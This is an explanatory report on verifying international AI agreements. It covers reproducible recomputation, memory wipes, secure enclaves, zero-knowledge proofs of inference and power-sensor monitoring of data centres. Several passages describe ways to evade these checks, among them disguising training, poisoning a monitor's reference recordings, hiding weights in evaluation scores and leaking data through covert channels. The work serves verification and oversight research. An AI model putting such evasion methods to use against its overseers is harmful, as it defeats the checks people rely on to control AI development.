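AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because they round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits large sums among many small units, and the split depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once.

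Cankaya's experiments suggest that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. Using standard software on several kinds of Nvidia chip, Cankaya got identical results, down to the last bit, as long as these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the software versions
- the exact weights
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the number of requests handled together

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the Prover can record it as one whole number per step. The contents of the other requests made no difference.

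The exceptions came from routines in which several units add their results to the same total in an effectively random order. They affected only some models with heavily compressed weights, and in one case switching to another routine solved the problem.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the chips' rounding. For the language model Qwen3-4B, it exactly reproduced the intermediate results of the model's building blocks, including all 71 million numbers compared in one test. This would help a Verifier that doesn't want to buy, or can't trust, the Prover's type of chip. It could also expose some false declarations, because a different chip or an unreported extra request often changes the rounding. But Qwen3-4B is small, with only four billion weights, and the program does not yet cover the "mixture-of-experts" design that most leading models use, although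 Cankaya's repeat runs on real chips included several such models.

Developers can also require that repeating a computation give exactly the same output. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for producing AI answers that outsiders can check. The system requires operators to keep software versions fixed and to forbid additions whose order can vary between runs. A verifier then checks whether two outputs are identical. Such rules slow computation by varying amounts. According to Cankaya, one set of routines that gives the same result however many requests the chip handles together ran about 20 per cent slower, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own.

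An exact match would make the assumption behind the sampling formula much safer, but software updates could make one harder to get. When Cankaya compared two older versions of Nvidia's software, intermediate results differed by 1 to 5 per cent. So the trusted cluster would need a copy of every version the Prover had used, including the company's own secret routines. The Verifier's machines would run those routines, but its staff would not have to read them.

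A match also shows only that the declared model produced the recorded answer. The cluster can easily check whether that model is on an approved list, but to judge whether a user was planning a crime with it, the parties would need something closer to an inspector. If cryptographic proofs came to require little enough computation, the Prover could show that its records were correct without anyone rerunning the workloads.

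### Work that never crosses the tap

Chips could do forbidden work on data already inside the building, and the taps would record nothing until the results left. The results might also bypass the tapped cables, since radio signals and power lines can carry data. Cankaya's draft describes blocking these routes completely as unrealistic, and proposes using filters, shielding and jammers to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave, but a page describing a new training method would take 24 seconds.

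The Verifier therefore needs some evidence that the chips had no time for other work. The trusted cluster can rerun samples to estimate how much chip time the declared jobs required, and the Verifier can compare the total with the site's capacity. This comparison would be imprecise, because chips are rarely fully occupied and an honest Prover may run its software inefficiently. Power measurements could provide a separate check.

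Another option is to leave the chips no room to store a hidden model. In a memory wipe, the Verifier has the Prover fill a machine's entire memory with random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. The machine can answer in time only if the data is there. Afterwards, the Prover reloads an approved model.

The wipe has to be almost complete. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A hidden model of one gigabyte would take up only:

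1 ÷ (100 × 192) = 0.005 per cent of the memory.

Real machines are still some way from this. In a first test by Amodo Design, an engineering company that also works on network taps, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped, enough to hold a hundred one-terabyte models. The main problem is the built-in drives, which are large and slow. If the parties allowed drives only outside the racks, a wipe might take about 43 minutes, tolerable once a week but not several times a day. Cankaya describes these experiments as early work and treats memory checks as an optional addition to the taps.

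### Why training is harder to check than inference

Inference, or running a finished model, suits this scheme well. Each request is a small, separate job that starts from the same known weights, so the trusted cluster can rerun any request without rerunning the others.

Each training step changes the weights, and the next step starts from the result. To rerun step 50,000, the cluster needs the complete state of the run after step 49,999, which might be 10 terabytes for a very large model.

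Suppose, for illustration, that a run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and the Prover saves the state 1,000 times. Each interval between saves lasts about 2.2 hours and uses 21,600 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 100 chips would need nine days to rerun one interval, and more than seven years to rerun a sample of 300.

Checking single steps would take much less computation. If a step takes ten seconds, it uses 28 chip-hours, and the same cluster could rerun 300 steps in three and a half days. But the run has nearly 780,000 steps, and saving 10 terabytes for each would take 7,800 petabytes. The Prover would instead have to commit to a hash of the state at every step, save the full state only occasionally, and regenerate the states that the Verifier asked for, which works only if repeating the training gives exactly the same results.

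It is still unclear whether rerunning a training workload would reproduce the original results exactly. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, and some common training routines add numbers in an order that can vary between runs, which can change the result. Alternatives with a fixed order exist, and DeepSeek already prefers them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. Training also involves far more traffic between chips, so a single operation that varies anywhere in the system could prevent a match.

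A first agreement could avoid the problem by allowing only inference at declared sites. Ordinary training would then be hard to pass off as permitted work, because the 10-terabyte training state is five million times larger than a million tokens of text, which take up about 2 megabytes. If every output had to be reproducible from an approved model and a few megabytes of input, an ordinary training step would not qualify.

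Unfortunately, the line between the two kinds of work is less sharp than this suggests. In reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are themselves inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a state with a small share of its chips at hidden sites might therefore keep training at close to its former speed, despite the kind of inference checks that researchers had prototyped. The essay concludes that at least one of these conditions would have to hold for the checks to slow training substantially:

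- The Verifier can account for more than 95 per cent of the computation at declared sites.
- Memory wipes take place every few minutes.
- Recomputation is so exact that hidden messages could make up less than 0.01 per cent of the output.

When the essay came out, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions, but later added a more optimistic note saying that such measures seemed feasible to develop at short notice. Amodo's wipes are still far too slow to meet the second condition. Exact recomputation could meet the third, if it works as well on the largest models as it did in Cankaya's tests.

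The essay estimates that meeting one of the conditions would delay training by at least a year while developers looked for methods that need less communication. If AI systems did that research, they might find such methods much sooner.

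## Can cryptographic proofs and sealed processors replace an inspector's access?

A trusted cluster protects the Prover's records with guards, filters and duplicate machines. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, which companies and researchers have already tried on AI models, need less equipment. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs approved code on data the machine's operator cannot read. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover does the whole computation itself and sends the Verifier only evidence that the result is correct. Enclaves add little overhead, but both sides have to trust the chip. Proofs don't require that trust, but they take far more computation.

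### How a secure enclave works

Suppose a government institute wants to test whether a company's model would help someone make a biological weapon. The institute won't hand over its questions, because the company could train the model to pass them, and the company won't hand over its weights. An enclave lets them run the test anyway:

1. Both sides read the test program and approve it.
2. The processor loads the program into protected memory and computes a hash of it.
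3. The processor signs a statement containing that hash, using a key that belongs to the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. If they match, each side encrypts its secret so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it in.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions and runs the test.
6. The agreed output leaves, perhaps a single score, and the enclave erases everything else.

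An operator who alters the program therefore receives no secrets but can still switch the machine off, so an enclave can't guarantee that the test will run.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial of this procedure. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The enclave combined an Nvidia H100 with a protected AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. The researcher wrote the test program using invented stand-ins for the model and the questions, and both organisations then approved it. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that.

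The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and have an enclave carry it out, but it involved nothing secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues list large clusters as future work, because the timing of messages between many enclaves could reveal how a model works. They put the slowdown from using a chip's enclave mode at less than 5 per cent.

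According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a later pilot used real secrets: the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. This is much better evidence that companies will accept the method. But the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, and a rival state would worry that the building's owner could tamper with the chips.

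Neither trial addressed whether the model in the enclave was the one that customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a way to check this. An enclave runs the safety test and signs the result together with a fingerprint of the model. When a user later connects to the service, another enclave can attest that it is running a model with the same fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone can download that model, so the prototype did not have to protect a valuable secret either. The scheme requires the company to serve users from enclaves, and it covers only the users who connect to them.

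In all these schemes, the parties have to trust whoever holds the signing keys. Trask and colleagues point out that nobody needs to trust the cloud company, and that anyone could run the service that checks attestations. But someone who obtained a chip's key could sign a false attestation and then read whatever the other side sent. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, so a Chinese laboratory would have to believe that the US government could not obtain their keys. Researchers have also broken into several earlier enclaves through chip flaws and side channels.

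### What a zero-knowledge proof has to achieve

A proof avoids the question of whose chip to trust, because the Verifier can check it on any computer. Cryptographers ask three things of such a proof:

- Completeness: an honest Prover with a true claim will almost always convince the Verifier.
- Soundness: a cheating Prover with a false claim will almost always fail.
- Zero knowledge: the Verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

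The warhead comparison had the same aims but used neutrons for the check. For an AI model, the claim that a system can prove might be "the model with this fingerprint produced this answer to this question".

The Prover first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then converts the model into a version that calculates only with whole numbers, because a proof has to show that exact equations hold, and the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic varies between runs. It runs this version, records every intermediate value and commits to the record. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion values in this record for a model with 32 billion weights and 16,384 tokens of text.

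Each step of the calculation gives an equation that the recorded values must satisfy. Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the proof relies on random checks that cover huge numbers of equations at once. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, and a small example shows how such a check works. Suppose the Prover multiplies these two tables and reports the result:

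| A | B | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 |

The last number is wrong and should be 50. To find out whether there is an error, the Verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and multiplies each row of B by them:

5 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45 and 7 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 61.

It then multiplies each row of A by those two answers:

1 × 45 + 2 × 61 = 167 and 3 × 45 + 4 × 61 = 379.

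If the reported result were correct, multiplying its rows by 3 and 5 would also give 167 and 379. The second row gives 43 × 3 + 51 × 5 = 384 instead of 379, so the reported result is wrong. The shortcut saves no work on tables this small, but for tables with 1,000 rows and columns it replaces a billion multiplications with about three million. A wrong result passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error, which is very unlikely when the Verifier draws them from billions of possibilities.

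In a real proof the Verifier doesn't have the tables, since one of them contains the weights. The Prover therefore commits to an encoded form of all its numbers, designed so that changing any one of them changes most of the encoding. Opening a few random places in the encoding is then enough to expose a false record. The Prover computes the random choices from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so it can't adjust the record to suit them, and the Verifier doesn't have to take part. Solberg calculates that a false claim has about a one in 10³¹ chance of passing Sable's checks.

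The opened places would still reveal a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge system hides the weights by mixing in random numbers, much as the random preload hid the warhead. Sable omits this step, and Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. A service that proved 1,000 answers a second would reach that number in 20 seconds. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

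### What FlashProve can do

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says the main motivation is that users can't tell whether a routing service or an attacker has substituted another model. It adds that proofs of inference could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

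Anthropic tested FlashProve on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits each. The model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token, and the work of proving depends on the smaller number. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. When it processes many requests together, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds.

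The table compares it with Sable, which Solberg tested on several smaller models. The figures for Sable are for the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on ordinary processors | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
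| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply |

Constantin attributes the range of 70 to 95 times to Anthropic. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 72 times for a typical batch, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites 71 to 93 times from the technical report. Song adds that the baseline is the time a chip takes to read a text. Chips usually take longer to write a token than to read one, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that writes long replies. The two systems also use different baselines, so the table doesn't show that Sable is the more efficient design.

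A company can't prove everything it does, because the proofs take 70 times as much computation as the work itself. A site with 1,000 busy chips would need another 70,000. But a Verifier that picks 3,000 requests at random from committed records needs only 3,000 proofs. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce those in under eight hours, so the computation is already manageable for an audit of short requests.

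The length limit is a bigger obstacle, because 1,024 tokens is about two pages of text, and an AI agent working on a software project may read and write hundreds of times as much. Proofs of training are even further from being practical. FlashProve covers only inference, and even if proving training required no more than 70 times the computation of the training itself, proving every step of a 90-day run would take the same chips 17 years.

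Another difficulty is that most companies don't run the whole-number version of their model. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from the ordinary 16-bit model on the most likely next token in 7 to 9 per cent of cases, depending on the text. If an honest company served the ordinary model and the Verifier asked for 3,000 proofs of one token each, roughly 200 to 280 would fail. The Verifier would have to tolerate that many failures, and those caused by cheating could go unnoticed among them. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply against a looser standard, which should reduce false alarms but also makes cheating easier. It doesn't check the random choices that make a model's replies vary, and if a company cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter text.

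A company could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its users. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard exams. A company might reluctantly accept such a loss under a treaty, but probably not for an ordinary audit.

A system by Song, an independent researcher, is meant to let companies keep their usual software. It checks a random selection of steps from the original calculation and accepts small rounding differences in each. Its default settings catch a Prover that falsifies half of the computation behind a reply, but they always accept one that falsifies slightly less. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving. So far the system has proved replies from quite small models, and Song lists the secrecy of its faster version as an open problem.

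Song also describes a leak that affects FlashProve and similar systems. The company can produce a proof only when the two versions of the model agree, which depends on hidden details of the calculation. Someone who sends enough carefully chosen requests and notes which ones fail will learn something about those details, even if the successful proofs reveal nothing.

FlashProve's programs could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's Claude helped write the system, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team had a computer check the mathematical proofs of the main security guarantees. Those proofs cover the protocol's design. Anthropic only tested the programs that implement it, so an error in them could still let a false proof through or expose the weights.

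### If the cryptography itself fails

Enclaves and proofs both depend on cryptography that nobody has yet broken. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

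Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any inspection scheme is affected. If the chip's signature scheme broke, a Prover could forge an attestation. If the encryption broke, anyone who had recorded the encrypted weights on their way into an enclave could read them years later, even if a new standard had since replaced the broken one. FlashProve relies on hash functions, and according to Razzaq, Anthropic says that this makes it secure against quantum computers. It could still be vulnerable to a mathematical attack that nobody has published.

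A treaty meant to last for decades should let the parties replace a cryptographic algorithm without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. They could also commit to each record with two unrelated hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. This would take very little extra computation, and it would protect old records that the parties can no longer rehash.

### Rules that need someone's judgement

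A computer can more easily check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations than whether an experiment was research into more capable AI, because the second requires someone to judge what the experiment was for. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* asks whether a Prover could prove a claim in zero knowledge when checking it depends on an outside source, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. It concludes that no method can do this for every such claim, however much time the Verifier has.

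A simplified version of the argument uses a secret drug. Suppose there are about a million possible molecules and 20 laboratory tests, and each molecule has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test. On average, about one molecule passes all 20, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. A company claims to have a molecule that passes them all and wants to prove it without revealing the structure.

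A cheating company could pick a molecule at random, invent 20 passes for it and otherwise follow the honest procedure exactly. It would then send the same messages as an honest company would if the laboratory really had passed that molecule. The Verifier can find out that the passes are invented only by asking the laboratory about the same molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So any procedure that reliably catches this cheat must also reveal the structure when the company is honest.

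The same argument applies to debate, a proposed way of checking advanced AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge, and even if only the honest one knows it, the judge or the opponent can still learn it.

The result concerns methods meant to work for every question when test results are completely unpredictable. It may still be possible to answer particular questions privately, and the result doesn't affect rules that a computer can check without outside help. But it makes it unlikely that anyone will find a general way to prove "an expert would approve of this" to people who aren't allowed to see what the expert saw.

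Having the outside source sign its answers avoids this problem. The laboratory tests the molecule and signs the results, and the company then proves in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signatures on 20 passing results. In an AI inspection, an expert could read the training code and sign a judgement that the run was permitted. The rival state would receive only a proof that the right expert had signed that judgement about the committed code.

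The expert has still read the code, so both governments have to trust the expert to judge honestly and keep quiet. They would have the same trouble agreeing on an expert as they have had agreeing on neutral inspectors. Where the outside source is a computer program, such as an AI model, the paper suggests that trusted hardware could run it and sign its answers. No person would then have to read the secret, but both sides would have to trust the model's judgement.

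### What a valid result leaves open

Even a flawless proof or attestation covers only the model, code and data that went into it. A company could commit to a well-behaved model, prove that thousands of answers came from it, and use a more dangerous one inside its own laboratory. The fingerprint only identifies a set of weights, so the Verifier needs other evidence that they belong to the model the rule covers, such as a record of the traffic at the site where that model is supposed to run.

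A proof doesn't show which computer did the work either. Constantin reports that Anthropic hopes regulators could use proofs to check that a company's chips are serving approved models. But Song explains that, in a similar design, a proof shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, whichever chip performed it. Song adds that producing the record afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest work, so the provider would save no money by doing so. That reassures a customer who suspects a company of cutting costs, but not a rival state. A government that had secretly bought newer chips could use them to answer every user's request, return valid proofs, and keep its declared chips for a banned training run.

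Enclaves do a little better here, because each attestation comes from a particular chip. If the Verifier knows the identities of all the declared chips, it can confirm which of them are running approved code when they attest. It learns nothing about undeclared chips, or about declared chips when they aren't attesting.

Neither cryptographic proofs nor sealed processors can make up for a badly chosen rule or false inputs. If a training log leaves out half the jobs, a program that adds up the computation in the log will give a correct total for only the jobs listed.

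### Questions chosen to extract secrets

The Verifier learns from a zero-knowledge proof only that a claim is true, but the claim itself can contain the secret. Suppose the Verifier asks how many of 10,000 conversations mention uranium enrichment, and the proven answer is 41. It then asks the same question about the set without one customer's conversation, and the answer is 40. Neither number reveals much by itself, but from the two together the Verifier can tell that this customer's conversation mentioned uranium enrichment. The proof makes the leak slightly worse, because the Verifier can be sure that both counts are correct.

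A test program can also hide secrets in its output. A dishonest evaluator could write a program that computes a real score and then overwrites the last digits with model weights. A score between 0 and 1 with eight decimal places can carry about 26 bits, enough for three 8-bit weights. If the parties round the score to a whole percentage, it can carry fewer than seven bits but is still precise enough for most decisions.

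In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could have spotted such a trick because it saw the institute's test code. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the owner of the model or data had the right to refuse any question. They also report that OpenMined was working on a way for researchers to keep their code private, which would make it harder for a company to prepare for a test. But a company that can't read the code can't tell a safety test from a program that copies out its weights, so it would have to rely entirely on limits on the output.

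The owner's veto is a drawback in an inspection, because a Prover that has broken the rules will refuse the question that would expose it. Beers and Toner suggest that laws could compel companies to accept important research. Between states, the closest equivalent would be a treaty list of questions that both sides must answer, with any others open to negotiation.

The parties could also add random noise to the answers, a technique known as differential privacy. Noise of about ten per count would hide the difference between 41 and 40 but hardly affect a count of 5,000. However, a Verifier that asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers can reduce the noise from ten to one. The parties therefore have to cap the number of related questions, much as they would cap the bits that an auditor receives.

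## What can physical sensors establish, and what do they give away?

A valid proof about one job doesn't show what the same chips did the rest of the time. But all computation uses electricity, and a Prover can't change how much it used by editing its records. A Verifier could therefore clamp a sensor around a power cable and compare the readings with those expected from the declared work. The sensor doesn't touch the Prover's chips or software, so the parties could fit it to existing data centres.

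### What a working chip gives off

A chip's transistors use a little energy each time they switch. Few switch when the chip is idle, but it still draws some power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle Nvidia A100, depending on what the chip had just been doing. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so a thermal camera gives a slower, blurrier measure of power draw. Changing currents also produce magnetic fields, which a coil can pick up from outside the cable, and circuits give off radio waves at their switching frequency.

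Inference and training load a chip differently. To answer a request, a model first reads the whole prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, and then writes one token at a time, which mostly uses the chip's memory. A busy server keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones, so its power draw has no steady rhythm.

Training repeats the same step. Each step runs a batch of data through the model, works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The speed of the update depends mostly on the speed of the memory, so the power draw briefly dips. When thousands of chips train one model together, they also pause in every step to exchange results, so the power draw of the whole site rises and falls about once a second.

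### Adding up the computation

In compute accounting, the Verifier measures how much the chips did and checks that the declared workloads explain nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Count the hours during which chips were active, and compare them with the hours that the declared work would need if it ran efficiently.
- Estimate the number of operations from the power readings, and compare it with the declared number.
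- Check whether the pattern in each chip's readings matches a declared workload.

A meter can't show that the declared work really took place, so all three also need recomputation or proofs.

Counting chip-hours is simple, but how many of them a declared run explains depends heavily on the efficiency assumed. Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, spend 30 days on a declared run of 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of top speed, the run needs 29 days, which accounts for almost all of the time. At 50 per cent, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve in training, it needs only 23. The Prover would then have to explain the other seven days, even if the only cause was slow software.

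Estimating operations from power has a similar problem, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The energy per operation also varies. It depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip fetches them from and the voltage. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most expensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. Even when the Verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The Verifier has to accept any reading that an honest Prover might produce, so it must allow for 2.19. If the work really cost 1.10, the difference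 is available for hidden operations, the cheapest of which cost 0.51:

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.1 hidden operations for every declared one.

The chip also needs time for the hidden work, which lowers the total. Kimpson and colleagues account for this and for the uncertain idle power, and calculate that a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because simpler number formats run faster. It is a theoretical worst case, but in a test they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the total above what an honest run might use.

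The limit falls if the Verifier knows more:

| What the Verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Only the declared number format | 116% |
| What the declared work costs when rerun | 34% |
| That hidden work costs as much energy as typical AI work | 7.1% |
| That the chip never cooled down to its lowest idle power | 5.9% |

Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. Rerunning the work helps only if the Verifier knows the clock speed of the Prover's chips, and no method of reading it from outside is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at around 100 per cent. Even 5.9 per cent of a site with 100,000 chips would be 5,900 chips, more than enough for the violations that Baker and colleagues want to catch. These figures come from the built-in energy counter of one type of chip. A meter on the cable would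 be less precise, because it would also pick up losses in the power supply and perhaps the cooling.

### Recognising training by its pattern

A Verifier who can't measure how much work a chip did may still be able to tell what kind of work it was. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power draw, but several such studies have appeared since.

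*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) describes software that distinguishes training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The software was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. But the readings pass through the Prover's own hardware, and a Prover who controls that hardware could replay old readings. The method would therefore need chips that both sides trust to report accurately.

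An external sensor avoids this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and detects changes in current. They took 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. When they disguised the training, it ran 28 to 69 per cent slower. The software still detected nearly all of the disguised training, except with one disguise it hadn't been prepared for, where it detected only 48 to 88 per cent. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

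A sensor on every chip may not be necessary. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole site and looked for the once-a-second rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the study tracked it with a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to follow a drifting tone. The method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would smooth out most of the rhythm.

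These results all come from simulation, and the underlying model of inference power has not been checked against measurements from a real site. Other work that repeats about once a second would also set off the detector, as would permitted fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Batteries that smooth a site's demand to protect the electricity grid could hide the rhythm completely, unless the Verifier puts a meter between the batteries and the chips.

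### Comparing a chip with its own declaration

These detectors all look for training. In November, Kimpson tested a monitor that looks for anything other than the declared work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). A Verifier using it doesn't have to guess how a Prover might disguise training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with a Rogowski coil. The permitted work was idling and inference with a small language model of 168 million weights. The prohibited work was training, either open or disguised in one of five ways. The monitor works as follows:

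1. It cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes the pattern of the current in each with 25 numbers.
2. A statistical model learns from windows of permitted work only. It keeps splitting them at random, and a window that is unlike the others soon ends up alone. The sooner this happens, the higher the score.
3. Separate recordings of permitted work set the alarm threshold, so that 5 per cent of their windows score above it.
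4. The monitor then scores the latest five seconds once a second, and starts an alarm when three out of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows of prohibited training, although it had learned from no examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference, and the monitor detected all of them. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, counting only bursts that set off a new alarm. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

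However, the margin was thin. In the disguised run closest to permitted work, the lowest score was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. The disguises also didn't adapt to the monitor, but a determined Prover's would. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time.

The monitor depends entirely on its reference recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record some declared activity, the monitor flags it as a violation. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. The monitor is useless until someone adds the missing recording, but the alarms make the omission obvious.

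If the Prover runs some training while the inspectors record what they believe is permitted work, the corrupted reference can make the monitor miss training without any obvious sign of failure. The threshold recordings in the experiment had 340 windows, and the rule lets 5 per cent of windows score above the threshold. When 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in all, were added, they made up just over 5 per cent of the new total. They also had the highest scores, so the threshold rose into their range. The monitor then missed every window of the best-hidden training run. It also raised fewer alarms on permitted work than before, so it appeared to be working well.

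An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the model was trained only on inference, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included the idle chip, the threshold ended up so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarms.

The Verifier therefore has to make sure that the Prover can't train during the reference recordings, much as an inspector has to establish that the first warhead in a template check is real. The recordings should also cover several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. Once the reference is recorded, the Verifier can test the monitor by running some known training. That would have exposed the honest mistake but not the 18 added windows, because the monitor still flagged ordinary training and missed only the well-hidden kind. The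 test therefore has to use training that is about as hard to detect as the kind the Verifier is worried about.

### False alarms across a data centre

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable for one chip. If a site monitored 100,000 chips separately at that rate, it would have:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 = about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

That is three a second, far more than any team could investigate.

The calculation is only illustrative, because a single alarm is weak evidence for a rate. By the usual statistics for rare events, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour across the site. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, with no alarms, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip. At that rate, a site full of busy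 chips would have 630,000 alarms an hour. The experiment also did not cover large models that run on many chips at once, or a company that serves dozens of models and would have to record them all.

Pooling the readings could help reveal the violations that matter most, since those would involve thousands of chips for months. Suppose that chips doing permitted work cause 11,000 false alarms an hour, independently of one another. The hourly total would usually vary by only about 105, the square root of 11,000. If 1,000 chips were secretly used for training and each caused one extra alarm an hour, the total would rise by 1,000, more than nine times the usual variation. The Verifier would know that something had changed, but not which alarms were real.

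This works only if the honest rate is steady. A software update that made every chip 10 per cent more likely to cause an alarm would add 1,100 alarms an hour and look just like the violation. The Verifier could also count only chips that stay in alarm for most of an hour, as a chip training full time should.

Readings can be pooled over time as well. In the simulation of a whole site, Kimpson and colleagues turned each five-minute reading into a factor:

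1 ÷ (2 × √*p*),

where *p* is the share of honest readings that look at least as suspicious. A reading that only 1 per cent of honest ones would match gives a factor of 5, and a perfectly ordinary one (*p* = 50 per cent) gives 0.7. The Verifier multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five 1-per-cent readings in a row are enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. After a single such reading, five ordinary ones bring the product back below 1.

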